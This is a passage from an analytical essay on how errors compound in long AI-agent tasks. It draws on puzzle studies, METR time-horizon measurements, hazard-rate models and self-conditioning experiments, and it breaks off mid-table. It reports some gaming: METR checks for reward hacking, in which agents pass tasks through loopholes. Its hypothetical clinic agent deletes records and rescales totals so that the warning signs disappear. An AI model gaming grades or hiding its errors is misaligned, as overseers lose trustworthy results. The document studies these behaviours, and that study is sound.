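If each token in a 1,000-token answer has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is correct less than 1% of the time. If the answer instead depends on only 20 key tokens, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the rest are almost certain to be right, it is correct 67% of the time.

The effect of length on reliability then depends on how k grows. If k eventually stops growing, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions, reliability stops falling too. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay.

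Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n, but their evidence does not establish this. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same in long texts as in short ones, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still decays exponentially, though more slowly. A token can also depend on distant context without being decisive for the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues call their formula a synthesis rather than a derivation, and acknowledge that nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

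Errors are not independent. If they cluster in some answers, more answers are entirely right than the average error rate implies. But one error can also make later errors more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examines how models multiply numbers of several digits. The last digit of the product is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two inputs, not on the rest of the answer. Yet the paper finds that models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, and did better when the preceding digits were correct. The paper suggests that a model may treat its own incorrect output as a pattern to continue.

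The third objection is that models can correct themselves, for example by revising an earlier claim in a later sentence, while LeCun's formula allows no recovery. But correction does not necessarily remove the exponential decay. If a model repairs nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.1%. The model can then write ten times as much at the same reliability, but its chance of success still falls exponentially with length. It avoids exponential decay only if the rate of unrepaired, decisive errors keeps falling as the text grows.

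LeCun's argument therefore describes what happens when decisive errors occur at a constant rate and stay uncorrected. It does not show that long answers must fail. For an agent, the error rate per decision is more useful than the rate per token, since a single decision may take thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Tests with multiplication and puzzles

Researchers have looked for compounding in tasks that can be lengthened without changing the rules. Dziri and colleagues (2023) used multiplication and a problem in which a model picks numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two adjacent numbers. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) later tested newer models on both tasks in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They read the 2023 study as suggesting that language models lack the capacity to combine simple functions into larger ones.

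Apple researchers drew wide attention to the question with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, seven take 127, and ten take 1,023.

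*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the puzzles. The models had to write out every move without running code. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models and puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning skills that generalise to harder problems.

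The formula pⁿ also predicts a collapse of this kind. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53% of the time, nine disks 8% of the time, and ten disks less than 1% of the time. Success drops abruptly because the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks.

But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people in a small boat, it went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

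Lawsen's paper, most of which the model Claude Opus wrote, is a reply to the Apple study. It makes several objections to the study's design:

- Long solutions may exceed the models' output limits. At 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models announced that they were stopping early to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the study counted these cases as failures.
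- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, the models did very well, although he ran only a few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing cases and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that output limits could not explain the remaining failures, because the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, so it always chose its most probable next token. Its performance still collapsed, and it failed at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18% of the time.

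The early wrong moves are good evidence that the models made real mistakes. The success with programs matters more for agents, because they can usually run code. A short program replaces thousands of chances to err with a few, making n much smaller. Many tasks can't be simplified this way. Sinha and colleagues point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that a model still has to choose and call the right tools.

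Newer models get further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both still had sharp limits, which differed between the two models. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded while GPT-5 Pro failed. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, but no Sudoku beyond the first. These models are now well behind the frontier, and there appear to be no published results on these puzzles for the models of autumn 2026.

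### Why a constant error rate fits poorly

Raju and Netrapalli tested the assumption of a constant error rate more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. They report that a formula of the form pⁿ does not fit such data well.

They propose that a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets, introduces small inaccuracies that build up over a long input. The model outputs a wrong token only when the accumulated inaccuracy crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, the noise rate r and the number q of plausible wrong directions. When q = 2, it simplifies to

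accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with pⁿ, with both set to give 50% at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When noise accumulates, performance is nearly perfect on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. Someone who tested only short tasks would overestimate how well the model does on longer ones.

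The formula fitted most of the results, including those from a Tower of Hanoi test. The prompt for that test supplied the procedure, and the disks had scrambled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the collapse comes from accumulated random errors rather than a failure to reason. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt required a fixed digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

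A good fit does not prove that attention noise is the cause. A version of the formula in which the inaccuracies build up more slowly fitted about as well. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a similar sharp drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks to errors at different positions that reinforce one another. All of these tasks are also mechanical, with one right answer at each step, unlike most of what agents do.

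A single error rate can also mislead because some steps are harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for a puzzle and asked for each move in a separate call, showing only the current position. This separates the difficulty of a step from the effects of a long history. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% at any step.

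Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, gave a very different result. With 15 pieces on each side, it takes 255 moves, the same as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. In a slightly smaller version, it typically got the hardest moves wrong by adding an extra piece to a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new position. A majority vote over repeated attempts cannot fix a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

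The hard steps also differed from model to model, so their difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone. Whether GPT-5.2 could finish depended largely on a few of these steps and very little on the many easy ones around them. Performance still fell on larger puzzles, mainly because longer rows of identical pieces are harder to copy correctly.

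## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

Premise 2 predicts that agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the evidence supports this. Most of it comes from METR, which compares AI agents with professionals doing the same tasks. How steeply success falls also matters, because it determines how short a task must be for an agent to do it reliably enough for high-stakes work.

METR measures task length in human working time, not in steps. If a two-hour task is a one-hour task with twice as many steps, pⁿ predicts that its success rate is the square of the shorter task's. But the longer task may also have harder steps, so success can fall because errors compound, the steps get harder, or both.

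### How METR measures a time horizon

METR goes through five stages:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four people per task. Their successful times set the task's length. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.
2. For each new model, METR's staff choose a harness and use a small set of practice tasks to fix spurious failures.
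3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set, up to a limit on time and tokens.
4. Staff check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing grade through a loophole instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

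The curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. At 80% success, p / (1 − p) is 4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.8, for example, the 80% horizon is about 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

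The curve uses the logarithm of time, so an increase from one minute to two counts the same as an increase from 10 hours to 20. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. The fit was fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and longer tasks. These two groups came from different collections. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate the result.

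### How time horizons have grown

Of the 170 tasks in the original collection, 66 were single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, and most of the others came from HCAST, a set of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025). Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

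Kwa and colleagues also compared samples of failed attempts by two models. Repeating actions that didn't work accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, compared with 2 of 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, against 8 for GPT-4. o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones and the two samples aren't directly comparable.

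In Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals for the newer estimates.

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
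|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made growth look faster. Since 2023, horizons doubled every 131 days on the new collection, or about 6.9-fold growth a year, and every 165 days on the old one, or about 4.6-fold. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The measured growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

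The testing software also affects the estimates. METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes under Vivaria to 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only two of the five models tested, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly different success rates under the two systems, so some of these shifts are probably noise.

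By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure agents. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In September, METR's page still listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

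In METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' capabilities in areas relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Constant and falling hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In his 2025 paper, Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human working time. Its chance of success is then

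p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is pⁿ with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord compared h to the half-life of a radioactive substance, because each further stretch of that length halves the chance of success.

A constant hazard rate also implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. Success therefore starts to fall on shorter tasks than Ord's formula predicts, but then falls more gradually.

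In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton tried a more flexible formula in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long components last, is

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

where s stretches or shrinks the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans.

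At k = 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the distance into the task doubles. An agent attempting a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard rate. A person with k = 0.37 would succeed 20% of the time at ten times their own 50% horizon. In a February 2026 post titled *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

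k describes how success varies between tasks of different lengths, and the same values can arise without any change in risk within a task. If the hazard does fall within a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first, perhaps because it has understood the problem, got its tools working and written tests that catch later mistakes. Errors would still accumulate, but more slowly than pⁿ predicts. The human figure would also fit the idea that people are better at recovering from mistakes during long tasks.

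### Turning a required success rate into a task length

A manager who knows the break-even success rate for a job can use these curves to estimate the longest task to delegate. On a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate p, as a fraction of the 50% horizon, is

(ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

For METR's log-logistic curve, the fraction is ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β). The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The values k = 0.6 and k = 0.9 are the ends of Hamilton's range. Zhao estimated β = 1.11 for GPT-5 on the original tasks and used β = 0.8 as an illustration.

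| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min | 62 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 1 h 29 min | 6.5 min | 30 s |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 31 min | 37 s | 0.8 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 1.11 | 3 h 27 min | 1 h 39 min | 11.5 min | 86 s |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 2 h 7 min | 46 min | 2.3 min | 8 s |

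On every curve, an agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on short tasks. A 99% success rate just breaks even when a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good. If the hazard falls during a task, the tasks the agent can do at 99% success are even shorter. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means that agents fail less often on tasks beyond the horizon but more often on tasks well below it.

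Horizons at high success rates are very uncertain. The 80% horizons in the table differ by about a factor of two, but the longest 99% horizon is nearly 20 times the shortest. The Weibull curve with k = 0.9 and the log-logistic curve with β = 1.11 have the same 50% horizon, and their 80% horizons are within three minutes of each other, but their 99.9% horizons differ almost threefold.

Choosing between curves would require precise success rates on very short tasks, which METR does not have. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and these would have to be so short that designing them and timing people on them would be hard. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since even a perfect agent cannot score above 99% if 1 task in 100 has a faulty grader. Kwa and colleagues were not confident they could measure even a 95% horizon.

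Evidence from mathematics doesn't settle the choice either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to models' results on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems. One assumed that success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, as it does under Ord's constant hazard, and the other was METR's logistic curve. The two curves gave similar rankings of the models and similar horizons. The paper treats METR's curve as a convenient summary of the results rather than an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

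Uncertainty about the 50% horizon also makes the 99% horizon uncertain. If Claude Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon is between 5 and 66 hours, its 99% horizon under a constant hazard is between 4 and 57 minutes. This range doesn't include uncertainty about which curve is right.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same speed as the 50% horizon. That follows if the curve keeps its shape as models improve, because the ratio between any two horizons then stays constant. The similar doubling times at 50% and 80% support this, but they don't show whether it holds at 99%.

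### How a mix of tasks can look like a falling hazard

The apparent fall in hazard may come from averaging over different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour of work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Neither risk changes as a task goes on. The average success rate is then 74.5% on one-hour tasks, 61.5% on two-hour tasks and 46.3% on eight-hour tasks.

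Almost all the hard tasks fail within the first few hours, so nearly every success on longer tasks comes from an easy one. This makes the risk of failure appear to fall steeply, from 25.5% in the first hour to 17% in the second, 7% in the fourth and 1.4% in the eighth. These averages therefore don't describe the progress of a single typical task.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has since proved that METR's curve is consistent with a constant hazard within every task whenever β is at most 1, which is equivalent to the 80% horizon being no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported meet this condition. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard, with some harder than others, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fit gave k = 0.53, which is below Hamilton's lowest estimate for the AI models,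 even though no hazard in the simulation was falling.

The curve is also consistent with a hazard that rises within each task. If hard tasks are common enough, early failures on them can hide the rising hazard in the other tasks. We cannot tell the three cases apart from the success curve alone, however accurately METR measures it.

Zhao therefore compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling hazard within tasks in either version of METR's data. For the five frontier models in the older version, the comparison suggested a rising hazard. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise. The analysis assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length,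 and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption.

A rising hazard could have two explanations. Early mistakes might make later ones more likely, or tasks might get harder for agents faster than human time suggests, perhaps because a 10-hour task requires a skill that no one-hour task does. METR never runs one task at several lengths, so its results fit both explanations. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shortened versions of the same task. Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment varied length while keeping the steps the same, and accuracy per step fell as the task got longer, but adding numbers is much simpler than what agents usually do.

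A mix of easy and hard tasks also makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. It can mean the task length at which an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts averaged over all tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of typical difficulty. Jonas Moss, whose 2026 analysis Zhao summarises, found that the two definitions give horizons that differ by about a factor of ten. A company using agents for one familiar kind of task could therefore get a very different success rate from the one METR's curve gives for tasks of the same length.

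### Where human time and difficulty part ways

All of these curves assume that success changes smoothly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, which could rise or stay level as tasks got longer. All 26 AI systems shared the same spline, so it describes how difficulty for AI systems in general depends on human time. A second version also let individual tasks, and families of similar tasks, be easier or harder than is typical for their length.

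Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the curves predicted results that weren't used to fit them. Both new versions did better overall than a version of METR's method that gives every system's curve the same steepness. The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises.

That flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks. On a nearly flat spline, the two rates would be almost the same. A steadily falling hazard doesn't fit well either, since the spline starts to climb again after 30 minutes.

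The flat stretch also makes some past growth look more impressive than it was. According to Lee, METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 between March 2023 and December 2024, and much of that increase lies in the flat stretch. Recent models' 50% horizons are far beyond it, so the flat stretch has little bearing on how quickly they are improving.

This stretch still matters for high-stakes work, however, because several of the 99% horizons in the earlier table fall between 2 and 12 minutes. If an agent is about as reliable on 30-minute tasks as on two-minute ones, a slight change in the required success rate could change the permitted task length by a large factor. Knowing which skills a short task requires may then be more useful than knowing how long it takes.

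### Criticisms of METR's human times and tasks

METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only. Of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the original study, 286 succeeded. Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with more time, so leaving them out can make a task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for failed attempts and found that this raised the estimates of agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

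ErnestScribbler also allowed for the small number of people timed on each task, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

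The growth rate would be wrong if the error changed with task length. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to more capable people, whose fast times would make those tasks look too short. METR would then underestimate how quickly horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Horizons of many hours depend heavily on these tasks, so they would be less certain than the horizons of earlier models even if there were no shortage of failures. METR says its confidence intervals are still very wide and that it is working on more long tasks.

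Another objection is that the people METR times are new to the work. METR agrees that it probably overestimates how long the tasks would take an expert, and compares its participants to new hires or freelancers. It argues that agents also start without background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on METR's own programming jobs, the agents performed as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' shorter times predicted. A horizon of 12 hours may therefore correspond to far less than 12 hours of work for someone who already knows the project.

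*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work because automatically scored tests favour clear-cut problems. METR accepts much of this and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate eight hours of an employee's work. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents do worse on messier tasks. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

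Kwa and colleagues checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects. Horizons also grew exponentially there, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks. The difference may arise because SWE-bench's human times are estimates for people who already know the code. These estimates may understate how long the easier tasks would take an outsider, which would make growth look faster.

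## How one mistake damages later steps

Premise 3 is that one error can damage later steps because they depend on earlier ones. This can happen in three ways. A later step can use a wrong result as its input, as when a total includes a wrong figure. A wrong belief can affect later choices, as when an agent misdiagnoses a bug and then spends hours changing the wrong file. A language model can also imitate its own earlier errors, which is called self-conditioning.

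People also pass on wrong results and act on wrong beliefs, but self-conditioning comes from how language models produce text, by continuing whatever is already in their context. The remedies also differ, because clearing an agent's context removes the errors it might imitate but does not correct a wrong figure already in a spreadsheet.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures spread through industrial systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects the next, with little slack, spare time or chance to use a substitute.

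In a tightly coupled system, wrong results spread because later steps use them before anyone has checked them. Interactive complexity makes people more likely to form wrong beliefs about what the system is doing. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Perrow's main cases, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Another instrument appeared to show too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, which was reasonable given what they believed but made the accident worse.

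Work can be tightly coupled without being interactively complex, or the reverse. A chain of scripts is tightly coupled if each one starts as soon as the previous one finishes, but its failures may be easy to trace. A large program whose parts share undocumented assumptions is interactively complex, but programmers can usually stop and investigate before they release a change.

### A wrong date format in a staffing plan

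Suppose a clinic asks an agent to plan nurses' shifts from a year of visit records. The clinic has 100 visits a day from October to March and 40 a day from April to September. Its records put the day first, so 04/03 means 4 March. The agent assumes the month comes first, and this mistake makes five later steps go wrong.

1. The agent loads the records. The software rejects every date after the 12th of a month, because there is no 13th month. The agent concludes that these records are corrupt and deletes them, which removes 221 of the 365 days.
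2. It adds up the visits for each month. What it treats as April is really the fourth day of all twelve months. Every "month" therefore contains six winter days and six summer days, and every total is 840.
3. The totals add up to 10,080 visits, but the clinic's annual report gives 25,520. The agent puts the gap down to the deleted records and scales up every month to match.
4. It forecasts demand. All the months look alike, so it decides that visits do not depend on the season and predicts 70 a day throughout the year.
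5. It draws up shifts for 70 visits a day. In winter, 30 more patients arrive each day than the clinic has staff for.

Wrong beliefs do as much damage as wrong numbers when they pass from one step to the next. The agent deletes the evidence of its mistake because it believes the records are corrupt, and it bases the forecast on its belief that demand is steady. Scaling the totals then makes the plan agree with the annual report, which removes another warning sign.

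Some date-reading software would hide even the first warning, because it switches to day-first order whenever a date would otherwise be impossible. No records would go missing, but those for 132 days would have the wrong date.

All five steps here are wrong, but most of the errors follow reasonably from earlier ones. An experiment that tests whether errors cause new errors must not count these inherited errors as new.

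### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that makes this possible. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, the model only had to carry out the plan.

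They measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs that contain no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If the total should be 50 but the model has 40, and the next number is 7, an answer of 47 counts as a correct turn.

All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main test were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without written reasoning. A model with 50% task accuracy after 15 turns gets about 95.5% of turns right on average, so constant, near-perfect accuracy cannot explain the result, and turn accuracy in fact fell as the runs went on.

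The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, and that decline must come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the histories were equally long, this further decline must come from the errors.

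Larger models handled long tasks better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to write the most likely continuation of a text, which also lets them pick up a new task from a few examples. After a history full of mistakes, the likely continuation is another mistake, and larger models are better at finding likely continuations.

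Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at tasks rather than to produce likely text. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned about each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning, so the training probably matters.

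Removing older turns from the context also helped ordinary models. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a coding agent may need to remember why it rejected an approach hours ago.

Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

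Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed runs annotated by other researchers. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. These estimates are loose because they count any agent that kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress. An agent that searches the same cupboard again because it wrongly believes the object is there would look much like one imitating its past actions.

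### When reasoning does not remove the effect

Reasoning protects a model less when its context contains a whole wrong solution than when it contains a wrong number. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two incorrect draft solutions. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. The table shows the share of correct answers on 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

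| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Qwen3 models had ignored wrong totals in the running-sum experiment, but here Qwen3-32B scored more than 20 points lower with the wrong drafts. The strongest models' scores fell far less, and on some other problem sets they didn't fall at all. Most models did worse even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

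Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced solutions closer in structure to that draft than the ones they produced from scratch. Reasoning may have helped in one experiment and not in the other because a wrong total gives a model little to copy, whereas a worked solution gives it a whole line of reasoning.

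The drafts came from a few of the open models, so they were often not the tested model's own. The effect is therefore broader than self-conditioning, though a model's own answers can also cause it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over fresh attempts improved.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed 38% worse on spatial mathematics problems and 40% worse on programming problems. The researchers chose programming problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so these figures do not describe ordinary work. Across their experiments, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes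 rose from one to five, but they tested this on small models.

They also found a partial remedy in training. Models that practised on conversations containing deliberate mistakes performed 43% to 60% better in such conversations than models with ordinary reinforcement learning. As in DAgger, the learner practises recovering from bad situations. Better training may reduce self-conditioning further.

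### Documents edited over many rounds

Errors can also persist in the work after the conversation ends. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a collection of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit came with a second edit meant to reverse it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original, so any difference from it counts as damage.

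Each edit took place in a new session, without the earlier conversation, so damage could reach later edits only through the document. The table shows how much content survived for five of the 19 models. The last column shows how much would have survived if every pair of edits had lost the same proportion as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
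|---|---|---|---|---|
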